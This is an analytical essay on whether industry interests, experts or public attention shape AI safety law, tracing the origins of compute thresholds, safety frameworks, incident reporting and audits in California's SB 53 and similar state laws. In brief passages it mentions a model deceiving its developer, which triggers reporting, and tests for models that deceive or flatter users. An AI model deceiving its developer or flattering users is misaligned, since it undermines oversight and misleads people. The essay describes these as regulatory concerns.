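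Suppose a developer can veto an audit rule that would cost it $20 million a year, and that a catastrophic accident would cost it $2 billion. It believes that audits would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent. That reduction is worth $1 million a year, so it vetoes the rule. Then new research convinces it that the chance is 3 percent without audits and 1 percent with them. The audits are now worth $40 million a year, so the developer supports the rule, although its interests have not changed.

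Rodrik calls changing π in this way a battle of worldviews. The challenger could also change u by appealing to an identity that makes the veto player care about other people's welfare, or invent a policy that the veto player likes better, as the Chinese reformers did. *Economic Interests, Worldviews, and Identities* (Ash, Mukand and Rodrik, 2024) presents a later version of the model, in which political entrepreneurs look for stories and slogans that change voters' identities or their views of how the world works. The model predicts that politicians will use both kinds of appeal more when inequality rises, and data on 60,000 American television advertisements from 2000 to 2018 support this.

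The advertisements are evidence that politicians think ideas win votes. They are much weaker evidence of experts' influence, because anyone can supply a worldview, including a lobbyist who persuades Congress that regulation would let China win. Rodrik's slides list as an open question whether there is any reason to expect good ideas to drive out bad ones.

### Why officials turn to experts

The political scientist Peter Haas argued in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992) that officials facing a technical problem often can't tell what their interests are. This gives power to epistemic communities, which he defined as networks of recognised experts who share policy aims, the values behind those aims, and causal beliefs, and who agree on how to test claims in their field.

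The process often starts with a shock, such as an accident or an alarming discovery. Established routines stop working, and leaders can no longer tell which policy would keep them in power. They ask experts what is causing the problem, what each response would probably do and who would gain or lose. The answers can change what the leaders want. Experts may then help draft the policy, and if some take jobs in the agencies that run it, their views can keep shaping decisions long after the shock.

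Haas argues that these experts, unlike interest groups, would withdraw from a policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs. They must also agree on a body of knowledge. He classes groups that share interests but rely on disputed knowledge as interest groups, social movements or bureaucratic coalitions. AI safety researchers might fit either description, since scientists disagree sharply about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

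Haas admits that earlier studies found scientists had only a slight and temporary influence on American policy, and that politics tends to settle an issue when experts split into factions. Cross's *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013) found that most of the research still consisted of single case studies and focused narrowly on scientists. Such studies can show that experts sometimes influence policy, but not how often they fail to.

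### Proposals that wait for an opening

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on US federal health and transport policy in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three "streams" that develop mostly independently. Problems come to officials' attention through disasters, bad statistics or complaints. Politics changes with elections, appointments and the public mood. Specialists write, criticise and revise proposals, often for years before anyone in power is interested.

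Most proposals are dropped at this stage. Those that remain tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists and to politicians. Occasionally a problem and a change in politics create a brief opening, which Kingdon called a policy window. A policy entrepreneur, someone who has put time and reputation into a proposal, then presents it as the solution to that problem.

Suppose a researcher drafts a bill requiring AI audits in 2023 and no legislator will sponsor it. Two years later an AI system shuts down a hospital, and a newly elected legislator wants a bill within a month. The researcher's draft already has definitions, penalties and a compute threshold, so the legislator introduces it. Without the draft, the legislator would probably still have introduced a bill, but it might have banned AI in hospitals instead of requiring audits.

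Kingdon gives experts less influence than Keynes did. He found that politicians mostly decide which problems get attention, while specialists have more effect on the list of possible solutions. He also found that interest groups were often better at blocking proposals than at starting them. An expert may therefore write an entire law but have no influence on when or whether it passes.

Such stories are easy to tell after a law has passed. In *Ideas, Politics, and Public Policy*, a review of this research, Campbell (2002) complains that studies often fail to identify how an idea caused a policy, and that many make no comparison with cases where the idea was missing. Policies that an industry opposed are therefore more useful evidence, because the demand-side theory at least makes a clear prediction about them.

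### American deregulation

Until the late 1970s, a federal board decided which airlines could fly between American states and what fares they could charge. Another agency had similar powers over trucking. Economists had complained for years that these controls protected existing firms and raised prices. Congress opened the airlines to competition in 1978 and loosened the rules on trucking in 1980.

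Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk studied both industries, along with telephones, in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985). They found that the regulated industries had largely opposed the reforms and lost, even though the main winners were scattered consumers who had hardly organised. Derthick and Quirk gave economists a large share of the credit. Economists were nearly unanimous, and leading politicians in both parties adopted their case and presented it as a way to fight inflation. Rodrik notes that there was also practical evidence, since trials of discount fares in California and Texas had shown how much competition could cut prices. Campbell cites the book to support the view that policymakers' beliefs about what is right can override their self-interest.

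A demand-side theorist can explain part of this. United, the largest airline, broke with most of its rivals and supported deregulation. Inflation also made voters notice prices, which in Peltzman's model makes an industry harder to favour. Trucking deregulation is harder to explain. The trucking companies and the Teamsters union fought together to protect hauling licences, which still sold for large sums because they kept competitors out. Stigler's theory wrongly predicts that they would win.

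But economists had been making the same argument since long before 1978, so their advice can't explain why Congress acted when it did. They also had an easier case to make than AI safety researchers do, because passengers could see that tickets had become cheaper, while nobody can see an accident that an audit prevented.

### The ozone treaty

Refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foams once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were drifting into the upper atmosphere and destroying the ozone that blocks ultraviolet radiation. British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by 2000.

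Haas's own study of the treaty, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), draws on more than 35 interviews and gives much of the credit to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers. They collected evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped write the rules. Their most important success was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, because this changed the situation for every other government and company.

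One difficulty is that Haas counted some of the officials as members of the epistemic community. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the network he described, includes John Negroponte and Richard Benedick of the US State Department alongside Molina and Rowland. Benedick led the American negotiating team. A community that includes the negotiators is bound to have influenced the treaty, but it is harder to show that the scientists changed the negotiators' minds.

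DuPont also had money at stake. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont's two main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with fewer competitors able to make them. But customers would not pay that price while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how chemical firms first opposed binding international rules, then supported them and raced to sell the replacements.

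Science helped to turn regulation from a threat to DuPont's business into an opportunity. The timing of the company's change of position suggests that commercial interest alone was not enough. DuPont had identified several possible substitutes by the late 1970s, and its CFC business was already weak, yet it helped to organise opposition to regulation and, in the early 1980s, stopped funding research on alternatives. It changed sides in 1986, after the discovery of the ozone hole had revived the threat of strict American rules. That year two DuPont scientists ran the available models and found that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their advice to support a limit on production.

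Public fear also seems to have mattered. When governments signed the treaty, scientists had not yet established that chlorine caused the hole, and the clearest evidence came soon afterwards. Maxwell and Briscoe think the image of a hole in the sky alarmed people as a declining trend never could have. They conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary.

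DuPont also didn't control the policies that followed. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall profits from the shrinking supply of CFCs and limited some of the substitutes that DuPont planned to sell, despite the company's objections. These measures suggest that DuPont didn't simply buy the regulation it wanted.

### The argument applied to AI

People who think expert ideas decide AI policy usually start from how little governments know about AI. Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments should learn to measure AI systems themselves, because they lacked the information to steer the technology. Few voters were asking for this at the time, but two years later Britain set up a public body to test frontier models.

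Advocates also point out that researchers had detailed proposals ready before legislatures wanted them or, in Kingdon's terms, before a policy window opened. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, recommended risk assessments before a model's release, outside scrutiny and reports to regulators. Some safety proposals also won votes against commercial interests. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 although OpenAI, Google and Meta objected, which is hard to explain if legislators only do what the richest groups want.

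The claim that researchers proposed rules before any company asked for them is too strong. Clark co-founded Anthropic, and several contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* worked for large AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing system in May 2023, two months before that paper appeared. Licensing still failed, so neither expert support nor a public request from a leading company was enough.

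In Haas's account, uncertain officials turn to whoever seems to understand the problem. For frontier AI, many of those people work for the developers. Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that companies gained influence this way. Officials' uncertainty may therefore increase the power of both experts and companies.

SB 1047 is better evidence, because the companies and the bill's supporters clearly disagreed. The supporters persuaded, or at least satisfied, a majority in each chamber, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

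### Convenient experts

The most serious objection is that politicians choose the experts who suit them. Some professors think the danger is remote and others expect a catastrophe, so an official can find one to support either a weak law or a strict one. The chosen expert then appears influential, but the official would have reached the same decision without the advice. Haas himself writes that leaders may consult experts to justify a policy they already want, and may blame the experts if it fails.

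Politicians sometimes choose experts who already agree with them. President Jimmy Carter favoured airline competition before he chose Alfred Kahn, an economist who also favoured it, to run the federal airline board. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and one of the three leaders of his AI working group was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill.

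The usual reply is that officials can choose only from what experts have prepared. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". Experts can shorten the list before any politician sees it by ruling out options they think won't work. Officials also tend to take the first policy that is good enough rather than search for the best one, so whoever has a finished draft has an advantage.

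Experts may also go further than their patrons intended. Kahn's board let airlines cut fares before Congress had changed the law. Newsom's advisers recommended incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and both are now law in California. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992), a study of nuclear arms control, describes a similar process in which politicians select among new ideas, and the selected ideas last and spread to other countries. American arms-control experts belonged to several factions, so politicians had a real choice, but they chose among ideas that the factions had written.

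The strength of this reply depends on how many groups have a workable draft. If only one does, an official who needs a bill quickly must take most of what that group wants. If safety nonprofits, universities and company lawyers all have drafts, the official can choose the most politically convenient one, and no single group has much power over the result.

Experts probably have more freedom over details that politicians don't notice. A governor who wants light regulation will reject a licensing requirement and accept a duty to report incidents, but may have no opinion on what counts as an incident or whether developers get 72 hours or 15 days to report one. The people who draft the bill have to settle these details, and their choices can determine whether the rule is of any use.

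## The case that public attention and industry divisions decide

The German sociologist Max Weber thought that interests make people act, but that ideas often determine what they do. Religious people in many societies wanted to be saved, for example, but they disagreed about what they needed saving from. Those who believed in an endless cycle of rebirths tried to escape it, while those who blamed political oppression hoped for a messiah's kingdom on earth. In his essay *The Social Psychology of the World Religions*, Weber compared ideas to railway switchmen, who don't power a train but decide which track it takes.

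An AI developer that wants to avoid costs could also lobby on different issues, depending on how legislators think of AI models. It will lobby about liability if they see models as products that may be defective, and about security rules if they see models as weapons that spies might steal.

Weber wrote that ideas very often have this effect, but that is little help in predicting when they will. Supporters of the conditional view try to be more specific. They expect organised interests to prevail when few voters are paying attention and the large companies agree with each other, and they expect experts and campaigners to have a better chance when voters are paying attention or the companies disagree.

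### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that industries simply capture their regulators. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students to study government agencies in the late 1970s, partly to test that theory. The resulting book, also called *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), found the theory much too simple. DeLong's *Models of Regulation* (1982) notes that Wilson offered no single explanation of his own because he thought it would be as unhelpful as a single explanation of disease.

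Wilson instead described four kinds of politics, depending on whether a policy's costs and benefits each fall on a small group or are spread over many people.

| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's name | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Spread out | Client politics | A liability shield for developers |
| Spread out | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | An audit mandate |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | A rule keeping a data centre out of a town |
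| Spread out | Spread out | Majoritarian politics | A public testing institute funded by general taxes |

A liability shield would save AI developers money at the expense of the people their models later harmed, who can't organise in advance. Cameron's *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching text on interest groups, describes the same problem with guns, where the National Rifle Association lobbies to protect gun makers from lawsuits while future victims of gun violence don't yet know who they are. But trial lawyers would lose business under an AI liability shield, and if they fought it, the result would be interest-group politics.

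Under an audit mandate, a few developers would pay and everyone would be a little safer. Olson's argument about free riding suggests that such rules should rarely pass. They sometimes do through what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, in which a legislator or campaigner can win votes or a reputation by taking up the cause of people who haven't organised.

Data centres are harder to classify. People near a proposed site may worry about noise and electricity bills, and the company has a lot of money at stake, so both sides have reason to organise. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that local opposition has blocked or delayed dozens of projects. A national rule requiring data centres to pay for their own power lines would instead be entrepreneurial politics, like the audit mandate, because it would save millions of electricity customers a small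 amount each.

Cameron prefers to classify policies by which side has organised, because politicians can change who a policy burdens and who it benefits. For example, the exemption for smaller companies in the three state frontier laws gave many firms less reason to oppose them.

The legal scholar Peter Schuck, whom DeLong cites, asked what happens when nobody knows who will bear a policy's costs and who will get its benefits, which is a serious difficulty for AI safety. A legislator who thinks an AI accident could kill thousands will see an audit mandate as a benefit to the whole public, but one who thinks the danger is imaginary may see only a favour to auditors. Experts who change a legislator's mind about the danger therefore also change which kind of politics the legislator thinks is involved.

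### Quiet politics

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, compares how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulate hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. The rules differed a great deal, but in each country the managers of large firms got the rules they wanted, often against substantial political opposition. Culpepper summarises his explanation in the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics*: "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

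Culpepper measures an issue's salience relative to other issues, so AI can have low salience even when voters tell pollsters it frightens them, if they ignore it when choosing a candidate. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 18*, notes that AI ranked well below inflation, immigration and health care among voters' priorities.

Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, explains that managers have two main advantages when an issue gets little public attention. They can afford a lot of lobbying, and legislators and reporters defer to their expertise. Few outsiders find it worthwhile to learn the details of takeover law, so officials often ask managers to help write the rules. A politician who wanted to overrule them would have to master a dull subject and would win few votes by doing so.

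In 1997, for example, the Netherlands set up the Peters Committee to write a voluntary corporate governance code. A former chief executive chaired it. Pension funds, the Amsterdam Stock Exchange and an association of companies that issue shares and bonds had representatives, but trade unions had none. The committee made forty recommendations, which Dutch companies essentially ignored.

Scholars of corporate finance treat this as a textbook failure of self-regulation. Culpepper thinks it was a success for the managers, who mainly wanted to keep their takeover defences. The weak-rules account explains AI companies' voluntary commitments in the same way.

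### When voters start to watch

If the public starts paying attention to an issue, journalists have reason to learn the details and politicians can win votes by opposing the industry. The industry may have as many lobbyists as before, but legislators now risk more by helping it.

Culpepper and his co-author Taeku Lee describe an example in Grossmann's interview *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (2026). In 2010, US Senate Republicans were blocking the Dodd-Frank bill, which tightened bank regulation after the financial crisis. Senator Carl Levin's investigators obtained about two million emails from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. In some, employees disparaged investments the bank was selling to its own clients. Levin read these out at televised hearings, and the Republican opposition collapsed within days.

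According to Culpepper, the Republican senators still thought the bill was a mistake but didn't want to be seen defending Goldman Sachs. They changed their actions without changing their beliefs about regulation, which matters for the comparison with the expertise view.

The bill's contents did not come from public anger, though. In Kempf's *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (2026), Culpepper says policy entrepreneurs usually provide the details, as in Kingdon's account of policy windows.

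Public anger also has more effect when a bill is ready. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed that technology companies were sharing users' data with spy agencies. The European Parliament was then considering a privacy law that lobbyists had been filling with loopholes. According to Culpepper, public anger turned it into the strictest privacy law in the world. The Obama administration had no bill ready, and by the time it wrote one, consultation with technology companies had weakened the proposal so much that privacy advocates no longer wanted it. The comparison is imperfect because the American government was itself doing the spying.

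Public attention can also fail to produce a rule. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, Democrats and Republicans agreed that its founder was guilty of fraud. But left-leaning news outlets tended to blame weak regulation, while right-leaning ones tended to blame his character. Their audiences explained the collapse differently, and Congress faced no united demand for new rules. The same could happen after an AI disaster if half the public blamed the developer and the other half blamed the person who misused the model.

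Even a successful reform may weaken when the public stops paying attention. In 2018 Congress freed more banks from parts of Dodd-Frank. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023. After technology companies lost a fight over privacy in California, they promoted weaker laws in other states, and Culpepper says Amazon wrote Virginia's. To protect California's law, Alastair Mactaggart, the property developer behind it, proposed a second ballot initiative that let legislators strengthen the law but not weaken it. Voters approved the initiative in 2020.

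It is hard to say how often scandals lead to regulation. Culpepper and Lee have surveyed nearly 70,000 people, and in their experiments, those who read about a real corporate scandal became more supportive of regulation. But that support may not lead to a law, and Lee concedes that the average effect across all scandals might be small. Their book is better evidence that scandals can overcome an industry's opposition than that they usually do.

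AI safety advocates may also be disappointed if public attention goes to the wrong problem. Culpepper predicts that either an AI safety failure or a financial crash caused by overinvestment in AI would bring major regulation. But legislators responding to a crash would probably write rules about investment and debt, which would do little to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, makes a similar argument in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026). He expects pressure to "do something" to produce a deal that combines many groups' demands, in which negotiators may drop frontier safety rules that conflict with more popular goals. He advises advocates to attach their proposals to those goals. For example, a campaigner who wants developers to test whether models deceive or flatter users could present the tests as a child-safety measure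 and a better alternative to age checks.

### When companies disagree

An official who regulates a united industry has few places to get a second opinion. If every developer says audits are impossible, an outside researcher may disagree but will know less about how the companies work. Once one developer says it already pays for audits, the official can quote it to the others. When developers disagree, a bill's sponsor can also claim business support without persuading the whole industry.

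Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that divisions within the industry can also help governments learn about AI. Developers know more about the dangers of their models than governments do, but have little reason to share what they know. If they lobby against each other, each may reveal facts that help its case, and officials learn from both. Callander therefore suggests that governments should try to keep the industry politically divided, perhaps by separating the companies with the most money from those with the most employees.

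A determined government can sometimes create divisions within an industry. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes how Britain reformed its banks after the financial crisis. Once the large banks saw that the government would impose structural changes, they stopped defending their common interests, and each began to argue about the parts that would hurt it most.

A split industry doesn't always produce a better law. Callander warns that the first companies in a market may lobby for standards that suit their own technology and keep later rivals out. In that case, officials can choose only between two self-interested proposals.

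It is also unclear how much unity helps business groups win. The political scientist Mark Smith studied more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, took a position. According to American Affairs, he found that the Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. The issues that unite business are often issues voters also care about, so politicians have a reason to resist. In Switzerland, united business groups lost referendums on executive pay and immigration, but they defeated an inheritance tax by persuading voters that it would put small and medium-sized firms out of business.

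These results suggest that public attention matters more than industry divisions, at least on prominent issues. Divisions probably matter most for technical rules that hardly anyone outside the industry pays attention to, and most provisions of an AI safety bill are rules of this kind.

### Who creates the attention and the division

A defender of the demand-side theory can reply that organised groups cause both conditions. Senator Levin wanted stricter banking rules and held hearings that made people angry about banks. Companies and campaigners can also pay for attention. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that the nonprofit arm of an AI industry super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections) ran advertisements about protecting children and jobs. The advertisements called for AI standards that would let American companies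 win. Leicht recommends much the same tactic to safety advocates.

Interests may also explain why an industry divides, since a developer that breaks with its rivals to support a rule may expect to profit from it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AI safety is especially prone to alliances between such companies and public-interest groups, as in Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists. If interests do explain the divisions, the conditional view adds little to Stigler's theory except a description of how one interest defeats another. Peltzman's version of the theory already allows for voters who notice favours to industry.

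Culpepper answers that voters in most places care about some issues, such as immigration and income tax, whether or not anyone campaigns on them. This doesn't help much with AI audits, which few people would think about unprompted. A better answer is that nobody can control when every accident or leak happens. No technology company wanted Snowden to publish his documents, but he did so while the European Parliament was considering the privacy bill. Lobbyists could try to influence how people interpreted the news, but they couldn't suppress it.

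This reply is weaker for divisions within the industry, because companies usually disagree when their interests differ. The views still differ about what happens after a split. If the richer side nearly always wins, the split was just a contest between interests. But if officials often side with the poorer companies because experts have convinced them that a rule is needed, the split gave those experts influence they would otherwise have lacked.

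### What the three views predict

Testing the conditional view requires measuring public attention before the vote, for instance by counting news stories or asking people which issues matter most to them. Otherwise an analyst could fit the view to any outcome by inferring the level of attention from whether industry won or lost. The table lists predictions from each view that evidence could contradict.

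| What to observe | Demand-side theory | Expertise view | Conditional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts provisions | Companies and other organised groups, or experts whose text suits them | Researchers and advocates, including provisions that no powerful group wanted | Companies on quiet issues; outsiders with a draft ready when voters are watching or companies disagree |
| What survives united industry opposition | Nothing costly, unless another organised group profits from it | Provisions that experts broadly agree are needed | Costly provisions only when salience is high |
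| What money buys | Votes and favourable wording | Meetings and delay, but few changes of mind | A great deal on quiet issues, much less on prominent ones |
| What rising salience changes | Industry concedes more, but mainly when a rival group has organised the pressure | When a proposal passes, more than what it says | Whether industry can block or weaken a rule |
| Whether new evidence moves officials | Only if it changes what a powerful group wants | Yes, even if every group's position stays the same | Mainly when it becomes news or companies disagree about it |

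## Where the content of enacted rules came from

Researchers proposed early versions of all four main provisions of the state frontier laws: compute thresholds, safety frameworks, incident reporting and third-party audits. But companies had also accepted much of this before any state required it. The first fact is consistent with the expertise view and the second with the demand-side theory, so it helps to look at who acted first on each provision and what legislators cut from the bills.

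The text of California's SB 53 matters most because the other states copied it. City & State New York (2025) reports that New York Governor Hochul opened negotiations over the RAISE Act with a near-verbatim copy of SB 53, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the two laws as almost identical. Illinois's law closely follows both, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

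### Compute thresholds

In 2018 the researcher Tim Hwang traced links between the hardware used for AI and AI's effects on society. By 2023 several groups were proposing that governments use training compute to decide which models to regulate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) explains that this measure is appealing because a developer can estimate it before training and others can verify it afterwards. The paper adds that frontier training is so expensive that a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

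Two large companies were just as early. OpenAI suggested a threshold based on capability or "resources like compute" on 22 May 2023, and three days later Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be the best option available. The academic proposals that Pistillo and colleagues give as examples date from July 2023 or later. Researchers inside and outside the companies often wrote papers together, so these dates don't show that companies had the idea first.

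California state senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, published an outline bill called SB 294 in September 2023. Its duties would have applied above a computing power threshold, but the bill didn't specify one. On 30 October, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Wiener used the same number in SB 1047, which he introduced the following February, and KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills* reports that he said the bill drew heavily on the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 53 kept the order's threshold, and New York and Illinois adopted it from SB 53.

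At first the 10^26 threshold placed very little burden on companies. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a 2024 news report, found that no public model met SB 1047's threshold, which by then also required a training cost of at least $100 million. Wiener defended 10^26 partly because it excluded existing models that developers had already tested.

Experts did not agree on the number either. Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, saw "no clear scientific support" for using such figures to measure risk. Ball objects that many thresholds missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Legislators kept 10^26 anyway, probably because the earlier texts used it and it was easy to check.

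The revenue test that accompanies the threshold is better evidence of company influence. Governor Newsom's working group had advised against it in its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), because a test based on a developer's size might miss influential and risky models that small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build. A month later, an Assembly committee added a revenue test of $100 million to SB 53. The committee's July 2025 analysis credits the figure to a transparency proposal that Anthropic had released nine days earlier. In September, legislators raised the figure to $500 million to satisfy opponents.

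Trade associations that wanted changes to the bill then quoted the experts' warning about DeepSeek in their letter. They may have believed the warning, but it also suited their interests because many of their members were large companies.

Legislators also weakened a recommendation to keep the rules up to date. The working group wanted a way to change both the numbers in the rules and the kind of measurement they use. The July version of the bill would have let California's attorney general redefine which developers it covered. The final version only has a state department recommend changes to the Legislature each year.

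### Safety frameworks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published the best-known early design for a safety framework on 26 September 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked each developer to say in advance which dangerous abilities its current protections could handle, and when it would have to stop. For example, a developer whose model could help someone build a bioweapon would need enough security to keep terrorists from stealing the model. Without that security, it would have to avoid developing more models with the same ability.

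METR credited much of the content of these policies to Paul Christiano, who had founded its parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center, after working on safety at OpenAI. It called the policies a first step for worried companies to take on their own, and said it hadn't designed them for policymakers.

But Senator Scott Wiener's office had already consulted Christiano's organisation on SB 294, according to the office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. The bill's outline would have made developers disclose which risks they tested for, how they would respond to warning signs, and when they would consider it dangerous to add new abilities. These requirements were very close to METR's design. The press release links to a news story of 13 September, so the proposed disclosure duty was public about two weeks before METR's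 post.

Anthropic became the first company to publish such a policy that same month, according to AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. These companies adopted frameworks while a senator in their home state was proposing to require them, and some may have done so partly to influence or prevent a law.

Governments then recruited more companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which carried no penalties. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point.

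By July 2025 the draft of SB 53 included a formal finding that developers had already volunteered to write safety protocols. Anthropic made the same point in its letter supporting the bill, which the California State Assembly reprinted in its September analysis, and added that without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes. Anthropic was much like the firm in the invented example that already pays for audits and wants its rivals to pay too.

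The table compares METR's five components with the law.

| METR's component | What METR wanted | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Name the abilities that would make further scaling unsafe | Define thresholds, at whatever level the developer chooses |
| Protections | Say which safeguards would contain the risk | Describe safeguards, including security for unreleased models |
| Evaluation | Set procedures for catching early warning signs | Assess models and publish summaries of the results |
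| Response | Be ready to pause if safeguards fall behind | Describe how assessments affect the decision to release; no duty to pause |
| Accountability | Let outsiders check, and avoid rushed or hidden changes | Describe any use of outside assessors, and publish changes with reasons within 30 days |

The law follows METR's structure closely but leaves out the most expensive part, a commitment to stop developing or deploying a model in extreme cases. The Seoul signatories had already promised this in writing, so prior acceptance by companies wasn't enough to get it into law. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would both have banned the release of unreasonably risky models, but neither ban survived. METR had expected regulators to demand higher standards than the companies had set for themselves.

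### Incident reporting

The working group modelled its incident reporting proposal on systems in older industries. National Law Review describes the proposal as a government system like those in aviation and healthcare, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. The group gave a better argument for requiring developers to report incidents, but Wiener and his sponsors had drafted that requirement before the group existed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed a version of SB 1047 that gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

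The deadlines also look borrowed. European privacy law gives companies 72 hours to report a data breach, and a 2022 American law uses the same figure for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. SB 53's 15 days match the deadline for American drug companies to report serious, unexpected side effects. Drafters often look for a number that courts and companies already know, though these matches could be coincidences.

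Aviation safety systems are useful partly because they collect reports of near misses, which are far more common than crashes. The working group's report listed this as one benefit of such systems, and the July draft of SB 53 would have covered some near misses. It counted any theft of a model's weights as a critical incident. An amendment that month also required a report the first time a model crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds.

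By September, legislators had narrowed several categories to incidents that caused harm. Under the final text, a theft of model weights must be reported only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign spy agency stole a frontier model, the theft alone would not trigger a report. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, which must be reported even if nobody gets hurt.

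Some of the narrowing had a practical reason. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) notes that the experts expected trouble defining an adverse event and finding enough staff to monitor the reports. A narrow definition eases both problems, but it also means the state will learn about many failures only after they have done damage, which the experts hoped to avoid.

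Prior company practice explains the incident-reporting requirement less well. Anthropic's letter listed incident reports among the duties that would formalise what developers already did, but the law had to create the system for receiving them. Companies sometimes published accounts of misuse, but they could choose which cases to publish and when.

### Third-party audits

Research on AI audits is older than METR's work on frameworks. In 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of colleagues from companies and universities recommended a task force on how to conduct and pay for third-party audits. Deborah Raji, Daniel Ho and two colleagues published a design for a third-party audit system in 2022. Raji and Ho later helped write the working group's report.

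SB 294 would have had a reviewing body check developers' disclosures and order audits as needed. SB 1047 replaced this review with private auditors hired by the developers, but Newsom vetoed the bill. New York's RAISE Act, as introduced, also required outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the final law did not.

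SB 53 is the clearest case of experts changing a bill. The bill had no audit requirement in July 2025. The Assembly committee quoted the working group at length and compared developers who assess themselves to students grading their own exams. The committee then added yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

The committee changed the proposal while adopting it. Bommasani and colleagues wanted many outsiders to look for risks in the models, partly because outsiders have no commercial ties to developers. The amendment instead required one auditor to check whether a developer was following its own plan.

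The audit requirement lasted about seven weeks. Legislators had removed it by 5 September, and the committee's next analysis lists the removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The experts' report had not changed, and the committee still wrote in the same analysis that audits matched the report's advice. This is the best evidence in California's records that opposition could defeat a specific expert recommendation.

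Illinois then revived the idea of audits, and DLA Piper (2026) identifies it as the first state to require them. They begin in 2028, two years earlier than California's would have. According to Mondaq, the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. But in 2025, commenters on the working group's draft had complained that evaluation standards for AI barely existed.

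Companies' existing practices don't explain the Illinois audit clause very well. Several developers had paid outsiders to test their models, but a yearly check of compliance with a safety plan is a different service. Six companies accepted outside auditors in the White House accord only in September 2026, two months after Governor Pritzker signed the law. But OpenAI endorsed the bill before it passed, so the industry was not united against the audits.

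### Proposals that didn't make it

Respectable experts supported licensing and strict liability too. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, also discussed licensing. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil argued for strict liability. California law already makes people pay for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care, but that failure is much harder to prove against an AI developer.

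Even SB 1047 would not have required a licence. The March 2024 version would have required a developer to certify under penalty of perjury, before training a model, that it could reasonably rule out hazardous abilities. A developer that couldn't do so would have had to adopt safeguards. A new state office would have reviewed the certificates, but developers would not have needed its permission to start training.

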